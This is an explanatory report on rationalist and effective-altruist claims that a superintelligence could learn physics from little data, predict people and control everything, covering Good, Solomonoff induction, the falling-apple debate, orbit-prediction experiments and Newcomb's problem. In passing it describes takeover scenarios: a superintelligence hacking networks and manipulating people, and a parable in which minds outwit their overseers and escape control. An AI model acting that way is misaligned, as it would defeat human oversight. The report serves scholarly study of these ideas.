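# Rationalist and Effective-Altruist Accounts of an All-Knowing, All-Controlling Superintelligence

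## The communities and the three claims

The rationalist community and effective altruism are two overlapping movements that grew up mostly online and have given unusual attention to machines more intelligent than people. The rationalist community formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, and LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Its stated subject is better reasoning, and its members devote much of their effort to AI. Effective altruism (EA) took shape largely at Oxford in the same years. Its members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a career, and some prioritize the risk that AI will end in disaster.

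Writers in these communities have described a future artificial mind that could infer how the world works from very little observation, predict what people will do, and control everything that happens around it. Together, these abilities would seem to make it all-knowing and all-controlling, a combination this report calls "total informational control". The term is an observer's summary, not the communities' own slogan. Few of their members claim that such a mind would be literally omniscient, and people who accept one of the three claims often reject another.

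### Good's argument and its vocabulary

The idea is older than either community. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction published in the early 2010s by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his conclusion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI. Good's full sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of what the two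 communities have written about AI concerns that condition.

Good's argument describes a loop in which machines improve machines, but it does not show that the loop speeds up. In Horgan's interview for *Scientific American*, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky explains what remains open. Suppose an AI improves itself by an amount δ, which enables it to find further improvements of size kδ. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the gains build up to superintelligence. If k is below 1, the gains shrink until the process stalls. With k fixed at 0.5, the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement; with k fixed at 1.2, ten rounds add up to about 26 times the first. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence favours the explosion. He points out that computer chess showed no diminishing returns once programs passed the human level, and that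 the human brain is not vastly bigger than a chimpanzee's. But he treats k as a fact about algorithms that nobody yet knows.

The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 lay introduction loosely based on a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a more dramatic example, in which an AI starts out making forty breakthroughs a year and each one speeds it up by about a tenth. If it starts on the first of January, it is making a breakthrough every second before the end of March. The arithmetic is roughly right, because intervals that start at nine days and shrink by a tenth each time never add up to more than about ninety days. But the result depends on the assumption that later breakthroughs are no harder to find than earlier ones.

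This process ends in a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. MIRI adopts this definition and follows the AI researcher Shane Legg in defining intelligence itself as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Both definitions are comparative. They place the machine far above people, but a mind could meet them and still be far from knowing everything.

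"Singularity" is a messier word, used for three different events. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized it in a 1993 essay, using it for the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways people beforehand could not foresee. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman 2023), a hostile history of the movement, defines it as the moment when AI equals or surpasses human intelligence. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), a survey of speculation about AI that is also critical, defines it as an irreversible and benevolent merging of human and machine minds. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using the word because it had collected too many incompatible meanings. Gleiberman suspects that the movement prefers newer terms such as "intelligence explosion" because they distance it from its fringe beginnings. Both motives may have played a part,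 though the critics' differing definitions tend to support Yudkowsky's explanation.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

These communities began on the fringe. In the 1980s and 1990s, people who took such ideas seriously gathered among the Extropians, a Californian circle around the philosopher Max More. The Extropians were transhumanists, meaning they wanted to use technology to overcome ordinary human limits, including ageing and death. Gleiberman describes them as decidedly libertarian and often hostile to the idea of government. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote on the Extropian mailing list. Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky started his own list, SL4, named after the highest "shock level" on his scale of ideas about the future.

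In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013. Its first purpose was to bring about superintelligence quickly. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would not be benevolent by default, and the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, the design of a machine that would remain good for humanity however much it improved itself. He differs on this point from Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, though journalists often confuse the two. Yudkowsky told Horgan that good outcomes would take hard work, that AI was a software problem whose solution could not be dated from graphs of computing power, and that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times.

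LessWrong grew out of a long series of essays that Yudkowsky began on a blog he shared with Hanson. Most of them are about thinking, including common errors of judgement, the use of probabilities, and above all Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In the same interview, Yudkowsky compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Just as a car cannot run without dissipating heat, a mind cannot arrive at an accurate belief without good enough starting assumptions and strong enough evidence. The comparison helps explain why a forum on human reasoning became a forum on AI. If a law limits how much a mind can learn from a piece of evidence, one can ask how far people fall short of that limit and what a mind closer to it would learn from the same evidence.

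The community has no membership roll or clear boundary. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) asked even people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent" to fill it in. Many LessWrong regulars would also call themselves effective altruists, but a large share would not.

### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

EA first focused on poverty. Two former hedge-fund employees founded GiveWell in 2007 to look for the charities that save the most lives per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill set up a society whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

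Effective altruism's concerns expanded from malaria nets to superintelligence largely because of an argument that Bostrom published in 2003. If humanity one day settles space, the future could hold so many people that settling it one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the expected number of worthwhile lives should make reducing existential risk the first priority, rather than speeding up settlement. An existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. It threatens the whole future, whereas delay loses only a tiny part of it. Bostrom counted superintelligent AI among the gravest such risks. Effective altruists use the term longtermism for the broader view that the very long-run future should be a key moral priority. Many members who worry about AI don't rely on this view,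 because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes and see no need to count people not yet born.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wider public. The *Superintelligence FAQ* soon cited Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk as worried, and Musk had given $10 million to study the danger. EA donors gave more money, and gave it more steadily, chiefly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also financed a big fund for a few months in 2022, before going bankrupt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor close to EA, gave about $34 million to AI safety and about $6 million to protection against biological threats in 2025, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

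Gleiberman reads this history as one of disguise and calls EA a Trojan horse for transhumanism. The continuity of people and aims is real. As early as 2002, several years before effective altruism began, the Singularity Institute was asking prospective donors a typical effective altruist question: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" But this continuity doesn't show that the movement's other work serves as cover, and the views of ordinary members fit that claim poorly. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that respondents would on average give about 37 per cent of the movement's resources to helping people in the near term and about 35 per cent to longtermist causes. Gleiberman could fairly answer that her charge concerns leaders and funders, and that the most engaged respondents would give 39 per cent to longtermist causes, compared with 30 per cent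 for the rest.

### Three claims that come apart

"Total informational control" combines three claims. The learning claim is that a superintelligence could infer most of how the world works from very little observation. Its best-known expression is "That Alien Message", a parable Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. The prediction claim is that a superintelligence could model people and societies well enough to foresee and steer their behavior. The oversight claim is that one system could watch and govern everything that happens in its domain, as in Yudkowsky's early Sysop Scenario. Together, these abilities are close to the traditional attributes of God, so several scholars have read the combined idea as religion expressed in technical terms.

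The three claims are separate, as an ordinary apartment building can show. A plumber who hears one knock behind a kitchen wall works out how the pipes run through all twelve floors, but she has no idea which tenant will complain about the noise, and she is in charge of nobody. The doorman knows who will pay late and exactly what to say to calm each tenant down, but it took him thirty years of watching to learn this, and he has no power over the building either. The management company runs the building, with a camera in every corridor and the ability to lock any door from its office, even though it is slow to learn and the tenants constantly surprise it.

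If the company can see and stop anything as it happens, it has less need to predict it, so oversight can partly replace prediction. Oversight can also provide data for prediction, since cameras collect the sort of record that took the doorman thirty years to build up. Evidence for one claim may therefore make another more likely, though it falls far short of proving it.

The communities' own introductions assert less than the three claims together. MIRI describes a superintelligence that breaks into computer networks, manipulates people better than people can, and performs scientific experiments to understand the world, which it would not need to do if it already knew everything. On whether such a machine could be confined, the same document warns that other teams would soon build a second, a third and a fourth, so it does not describe one mind in charge of everything. The *Superintelligence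 FAQ* hedges the prediction claim, saying that a superintelligence "might" grasp the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiates with. Vinge's singularity concerns people's inability to predict the machine and does not imply that the machine can predict them.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to exert "effective control over major features of its domain". A world government could meet that definition without any AI, and control over major features is much less than control over everything.

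### What members say they believe

Amadori and colleagues sort expert statements about where AI is heading, many of them from outside the two communities, into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine includes largely the same expectation of rapid progress but holds that humans will lose control, either suddenly to one system or gradually to many. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work but leave the basic economic and geopolitical order in place. A person could hold any of these views without believing that a machine will know everything.

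Concern about AI among effective altruists has grown for a decade. Global health and poverty clearly led the first EA survey, in 2015. By 2024, AI risk had drawn level with it in a survey with about 1,850 responses, and 35 per cent of respondents called AI a top priority. People disagree about the ideas behind that concern. Pedersen and Moss found that answers on longtermism clustered into two groups, supporters and opponents, and that respondents were on average mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds.

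The people who work on the problem are more worried. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. In February of that year, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95. The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. About 73 per cent favoured more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, while the group leaned very slightly towards less effort on takeover by a misaligned AI.

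These figures come from a selected group. One commenter objected that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A second listed several rival camps, including MIRI, and guessed, without knowing exactly who had been invited, that the summit had done neither very well nor very badly at including each camp's sharpest critics of the consensus. A third compared the survey with a forecasting tournament that asked a narrower question, which did not count disempowerment. Even with the most extreme answers at each end left out, experts and experienced forecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 anywhere from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

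The leaders' survey did not ask about the three claims either. Someone who answers 25 per cent may think a superintelligence could deduce physics from a handful of observations, or may only expect many capable machines with careless owners. The numbers cover only danger and dates, so the evidence for what members think such a mind could know comes from their essays and stories.

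## How much a superintelligence could learn from little data

Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* illustrates the claim that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from little data. Humans represent the superintelligence, and they get their data from flickering stars instead of a camera.

### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one per second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each change conveys one bit. The stars lie all over the galaxy, yet the light from their changes reaches Earth at one-second intervals, so the process seems to centre on Earth.

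Within hours, people notice that the bits fall into groups of 32, each closely resembling the one before. After 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, the sequence roughly repeats, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide. Each cell seems to hold four eight-bit numbers. People first take the grid for a picture made by creatures with four primary colours, but neighbouring cells are more alike along the rows than down the columns, which an ordinary flat picture would not produce. The stars stop after seven weeks, with 256 rows complete. The whole message comes to 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which is less than one uncompressed frame from a cheap webcam.

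After years of analysis, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Because people can always fit a theory to numbers they have already seen, someone occasionally shows the first 32 rows to gifted students who have never looked at the message and asks them to predict the other 224. The students keep arriving at the same two theories.

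Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton model and show that the five-dimensional objects have moved slightly. The third grid, after another decade, provides information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. The humans live in a simulation and think far faster than the rather unintelligent beings running it, whom they eventually outwit, escaping their control.

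Yudkowsky concludes that people, even Einstein, fall "a million light-years" short of using their observations efficiently. A superintelligence that reasons by Bayes's theorem and looks through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis", he writes, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. Yudkowsky adds that the machine might not favor this hypothesis over Newton's older theory, and that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. The third frame is a sensible choice because two positions of the apple give a speed and a third gives the first sign of acceleration.

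A story cannot show that such inference would work, since its author decides which theory turns out to be right. The physicists in this one also rely on more than the message itself. Their whole civilization spends ten years thinking about each frame, and they already have centuries of mathematics and the physics of their own universe. Yudkowsky answers that a fast enough machine could fit those ten years of thought between two frames, and that pure mathematics would supply the hypotheses anyway. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it, and Yudkowsky thinks mathematicians would have invented calculus even if nobody had ever seen a billiard ball speed up.

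### The ideal learner

Yudkowsky measures human inefficiency against Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff devised in the early 1960s. It turns Ockham's razor, the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation, into arithmetic. The data are a string of bits, x. A hypothesis is any computer program, and its weight before any data arrive is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A program one bit longer than another therefore starts with half the weight. The total weight of the programs that fit the data is

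M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over every program p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next bit will be b is M(xb) / M(x). (The programming language must be one in which no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one. Otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1.)

Learning then works by elimination. Suppose only three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1, so the shortest holds 78 per cent of the total. If the shortest predicts that the next bit is 0 and the other two predict 1, the method gives 1 a probability of 9/41, or 22 per cent. If the next bit is 1, the method eliminates the shortest program, and the 12-bit program then holds 89 per cent of the remaining weight.

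The example also shows how much information one bit can carry. The information in an outcome is the base-2 logarithm of one over its prior probability. Here the surprising 1 would carry 2.2 bits and the likely 0 only 0.36, for a probability-weighted average of 0.76. That average can never exceed one bit, which it reaches only when both outcomes are equally likely. Yudkowsky states the limit in terms of hypotheses, saying that nobody should expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He adds that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

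These limits still allow an ideal learner to learn a great deal from little data. If some program of length ℓ generates the data, M(x) can never fall below 2^(−ℓ), however long x becomes. M(x) at least halves each time the method gives the bit that comes next a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ℓ times. According to one LessWrong commenter, Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits. If 500 bits of law were enough to generate everything a camera records, an ideal learner would make at most 500 such mistakes, while a single webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than seven million bits. This comparison is the main reason the learning claim seems plausible.

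No machine can carry out this method. Computing M(x) would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and some programs run for ever without printing anything further. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell programs that never finish from programs that are merely slow. Running every program for longer and longer gives estimates that rise towards M(x), but nobody can know how close they are. A time limit on each program would make the sum computable but still impractical, since there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ bit strings of length 500 and only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real mind has to find good hypotheses without trying them all, and the formula doesn't show how well any way of doing that would work.

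Yudkowsky does not expect any mind to get close to the ideal. He would like to say that no one, not even a superintelligence, "will ever come remotely close to making efficient use of their sensory information", but he does not trust himself to set limits on such a mind. He would still bet money on it, though not at extreme odds. His serious claim is therefore about how far a mind could surpass human performance, which he illustrates with the apple.

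### The falling apple

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal checked Yudkowsky's illustration in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would have good reason to believe the theories, since even a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations by chance. On this reading, three frames of a falling apple should put Newtonian gravity near the top of the machine's list of candidate theories, and one frame each of an apple and some grass should make general relativity fairly likely.

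titotal grants the machine a lot. It somehow decodes the image file, and its mathematics is flawless. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, some vanish on one side and others appear on the opposite side. From this the machine could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that motion need not be uniform. But the returns then shrink quickly, because frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 did not. A 400-megapixel photograph of a dark room, with the lens cap on, is hardly more informative than the same picture from a toy camera.

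Under Newton's law, every mass attracts every other with a force Gm₁m₂/r². The video is misleading about this, because two apples dropped side by side do not visibly approach each other. Their mutual attraction is tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by the mass of one apple gives its acceleration. The post skips this division and uses roughly the same number for the force and the acceleration, which makes other figures wrong too.

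| Quantity | titotal's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in ten seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide in empty space | 5 days | about 30 hours |
| Mercury's anomaly, per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

The conclusion still holds easily after the corrections. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel, and three frames at ordinary webcam speed span a fifteenth of a second, not ten seconds. The post gives the force of a gentle breeze as 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. When Henry Cavendish measured gravitational attraction in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

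The apples accelerate downwards, but many theories explain that. The camera may be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground may pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine has to suppose an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view, centred millions of metres away. It also has no evidence that gravity weakens with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop.

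Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Near the Earth's surface the two differ by roughly one part in a billion, so for a falling apple they predict the same pixels. Bayes's theorem gives

P(Newton | frames) / P(Einstein | frames) = [P(Newton) / P(Einstein)] × [P(frames | Newton) / P(frames | Einstein)].

When Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same frames, the likelihood ratio is 1, so watching the frames doesn't change the machine's odds. If Einstein's theory takes ten more bits to write down, Newton's starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable, and that ratio stays the same no matter how many such frames the machine sees.

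An observation where the two theories predict different results would change this. Einstein's theory predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, while Newton's predicts half as much if light is treated as ordinary particles. Suppose astronomers at an eclipse measure 1.75 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then about 14,000 to one for Einstein's theory, which turns prior odds of 1,000 to one for Newton's into odds of about 14 to one for Einstein's.

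On titotal's reading, Yudkowsky's sentence is wrong about general relativity. On a weaker reading it is true but uninformative, because a literal Solomonoff inductor gives every computable theory, including general relativity, some weight before the first frame. The more interesting reading, between these two, is that a mind with limited computing power would find general relativity worth singling out after seeing so little. Whether that is true depends on how simple the theory is.

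### How simple is Einstein's theory?

One commenter on the post argued that general relativity also predicts the inverse-square law wherever gravity is weak, so there is no reason to treat Newton's theory as the default. The commenter added that a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's theory just as simple, or simpler. titotal replied that Newton's theory takes fewer symbols to write down and fewer lines of code to simulate. The commenter objected that this confuses the simplicity of a theory with the effort of calculating from it, and noted that physicists admire the theory of the strong nuclear force for its elegant equations even though they often cannot solve them.

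Solomonoff's formula supports each of them on one point. It ignores how long a program runs, as the commenter wanted, but its hypotheses are programs that print the data, so any code needed to get from an equation to pixels adds to their length. Switching programming languages also changes a program's length by up to some fixed number of bits, which makes little difference after a billion informative bits but can determine which hypothesis is favored after three frames. There is no neutral language for settling whether Newton's or Einstein's theory starts with the higher probability.

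titotal and the commenter disagreed less by the end of the exchange. titotal allowed that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, and the commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim. Einstein already knew a great deal. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, lists Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, the failure of the Michelson–Morley experiment to detect any change in the speed of light as the Earth moves, and measurements showing, to about one part in a billion, that all bodies fall at the same rate. The only observation then known to conflict with Newton's theory of gravity was the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

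This history supports Yudkowsky more than titotal admits. Einstein did not need much data about gravity, and one of his main clues is visible in the video, where two apples fall side by side at the same rate. That clue led him to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent, though the apples also look like evidence against an attraction between masses. The accelerating spaceship that the post offers as a rival explanation is close to the thought experiment he started from. But Einstein also needed to know that the speed of light is constant, which the webcam footage cannot show. He got that from electromagnetism and from instruments that physicists had built for the purpose.

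Another commenter objected that, under any theory of the apple, the laws of physics alone don't determine the pixels. A program that outputs the video must also specify that there is a camera, that it is on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. These "bridge rules" take up far more space than the laws, so the 500-bit estimate badly understates the length of the full hypothesis. An ideal learner might even prefer more complicated laws that needed simpler bridge rules. A defender of the claim replied that a megabyte of bridge rules might be enough, and that a gigabyte of video, with sky and ground in view, could plausibly let an ideal learner find the laws. A gigabyte holds an hour or two of ordinary compressed webcam footage, which is far more than three frames, though finding the laws from it would still be astonishing.

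titotal had one more trick. Both pictures in the post were computer graphics, and neither program contained Newton's gravity or Einstein's. Some commenters replied that the origin of a picture is itself evidence, because somebody had to make it, and only some laws of physics permit chemistry, apples and people who build cameras. The reply is sound as far as it goes. But to use it, a mind would have to work out from bare equations which universes produce apple growers, which is a much bigger calculation than anything in the physics of falling.

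### Machines that predict orbits

Researchers have since run a version of the experiment on real AI systems, using planets instead of apples. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions without knowing what moved them. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and the same law covered tides and cannonballs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network would also go from predicting orbits to finding the force behind them. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It was trained only to predict each planet's next position, and it did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect score).

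Vafa and colleagues then gave the model some true values of the force on the planets and trained it to fill in the others. Its answers were poor. When they searched for the formula that best matched those answers, they found a different, senseless one for each of five samples of solar systems, so the model's excellent predictions had not brought it any closer to Newton's law. In one of these formulas, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple comparison method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law all five times.

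The design of the training data explains part of this. The simulations left out the small gravitational pulls between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a network that continued ellipses could predict orbits as well as one that calculated forces. The data therefore gave a likelihood ratio of 1 between Kepler's laws and Newton's, as the apple does between Newton's theory and Einstein's.

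In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified what determines whether a network learns the shape of an orbit or the force that produces it. The earlier network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Its internal map of space was too imprecise to give the reliable distances it needed to find an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The new network predicted well, but like Kepler it still relied on the shape of the orbit. Given the last 100 positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² about 0.998) and the force only roughly (about 0.9).

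When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, and it encoded the force instead, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics because they fix both where a planet is and how fast it is moving. The Newtonian network predicted long stretches less accurately than the one that fit ellipses, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

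This result only partly supports the learning claim. A very general assumption, that the next moment depends only on the last few, succeeded where billions of additional data points had failed, so a mind with good assumptions could learn much more from the same evidence. But Liu and colleagues had two advantages that a superintelligence facing unknown physics would lack. They knew the right answer when they chose the assumption, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it.

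Large language models did little better in a small side experiment by Vafa and colleagues. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received a planet's position at 450 moments, with the force filled in at ten of them. They were not told that these numbers were forces. Within one solar system the force depends only on distance, so ten values should be plenty for anyone who thinks of gravity to infer the rest. Most of the models' answers were poor. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have come out since.

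Low scores can also result from a faulty test. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on six physics benchmarks and judged only 12 to be real errors of physics, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Repairing the faulty questions raised scores that had been as low as 30 per cent to as much as 94 per cent. Current models have evidently learned a great deal of known physics, but they learned it from what people wrote, so it is hard to find out what they could have worked out on their own.

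One way round this is to train a model only on old texts. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model with no knowledge from after 1911 could rediscover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes some early attempts. An independent researcher trained a model on writing from before 1900 and presented it with the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without following the reasoning.

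Another team's model, with a cutoff of 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, a sign that later material had slipped into its training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to pretend it lives in the past does not work reliably either. Talkie, one of the largest of these period models, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 260 billion tokens (word fragments), all published before 1930. These models are small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about a superintelligence. They also have far more data and far less intelligence than the machine Yudkowsky imagined.

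### Pure thought and experiment

Mathematics is a way to see what thought can do without new data. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed some 80 years earlier. According to Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, told reporters that this was a genuine conceptual advance. The system had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, although it still drew on ideas already in the literature.

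Refuting Erdős's conjecture required no new observations. The axioms of mathematics already determined the answer, but for eight decades nobody had the right idea for finding it. This supports one half of the learning claim, that people fail to deduce a great deal from the information they already have. It is also evidence against Zahavy's thesis that language models are structurally incapable of the creative leap from experience to new axioms, but it is not decisive, because the system worked within existing mathematics and did not have to propose new laws of nature.

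The other half of the claim concerns facts that differ from one possible world to another, which a superintelligence could not learn by proof alone. Newton's and Einstein's theories are both mathematically consistent, so only an observation on which their predictions differ can show which one describes the world. Much of what people would want to know is more specific than a law of physics. Identifying one person among eight billion takes just 33 bits of information, but those bits have to come from evidence that varies with who the person is.

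A machine that can act can seek out informative observations. Zhang reports that some research groups are building automated laboratories in which an AI chooses and plans the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results shape the next hypothesis. The News International reports that AI is already running laboratory experiments. Someone watching a video of falling apples soon learns almost nothing from each new frame, because the frames are predictable. An experimenter can instead choose a measurement whose result is in doubt, and so learn as much as Yudkowsky's one-bit limit allows. Twenty yes-or-no experiments, each ruling out half of the remaining theories, would single out one theory among a million.

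titotal accepts most of this. The post concedes that an AI could derive the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, and that no real system would have only two or three frames to work with. A model trained on the internet starts out with the published results of several centuries of experiments. Beyond those results, it has to wait for the world. Better reasoning can cut the number of experiments a question needs, but it cannot make a cell culture grow faster or bring an eclipse forward, and in chaotic systems such as the weather even excellent measurements soon go out of date.

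## The all-knowing predictor and Roko's basilisk

A superintelligence that has to wait for cell cultures to grow and eclipses to occur might still be good at predicting people, because they constantly produce evidence about themselves. Omega, a stock character in rationalist writing, predicts people almost perfectly. The character comes from a puzzle about rational choice, and readers accept its accuracy for the sake of the puzzle, as physics students accept a frictionless plane. That accuracy is not an estimate of what machines will be able to do.

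### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to discuss it in print and credited Newcomb, according to the University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Newcomb's problem*. Yudkowsky retold it in January 2008 in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy.

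Omega sets two boxes in front of a player and flies away. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B. Omega put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the player would take only that box. It has played 100 times and been right every time.

Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. The average winnings, given each choice, are

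one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

These are equal when p is 0.5005, so taking one box wins once Omega's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent. *The expected value approach to Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post, gives the same figure. At 60 per cent accuracy, taking one box yields $600,000 on average and taking both yields $401,000, so even a friend who guesses right three times in five could be the predictor. The threshold is low because the prizes are so unequal. If box B could hold only $2,000, the threshold would be 75 per cent.

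Causal decision theorists, who judge an act only by what it brings about, take both boxes. Omega has already left, and nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. If q is the probability that it holds the million, taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. These theorists admit that people like them end up with less money. They reply that Omega has chosen to reward an irrational disposition, and that once the boxes are on the table it is too late to acquire it. The LessWrong post's objection that taking both boxes amounts to betting that Omega got it wrong is unfair. A player can be certain that Omega got it right, expect box B to be empty, and still take both boxes because doing so yields $1,000 more than taking box B alone.

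Yudkowsky takes one box. The summary that LessWrong published with a later rerun of his post gives his reason as "Rationalists should win", with the advice that anyone whose way of thinking keeps losing should change it. His interest in AI led him to want a theory that would explain why one-boxing is correct. Anyone who has a program and its inputs can predict its output perfectly by running it, provided nothing random affects the result. An AI might have to deal with copies of itself, or with other programs that have read its code, so a perfect predictor is a realistic possibility for software.

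The clearest case is a game against an exact copy of oneself. LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* gives an example. If both players cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects, since that pays $5 more if the copy cooperates and $1 more if it doesn't. The copy reasons the same way, so both get $1. But the two players were always going to make the same move, so the only possible outcomes were $10 each or $1 each.

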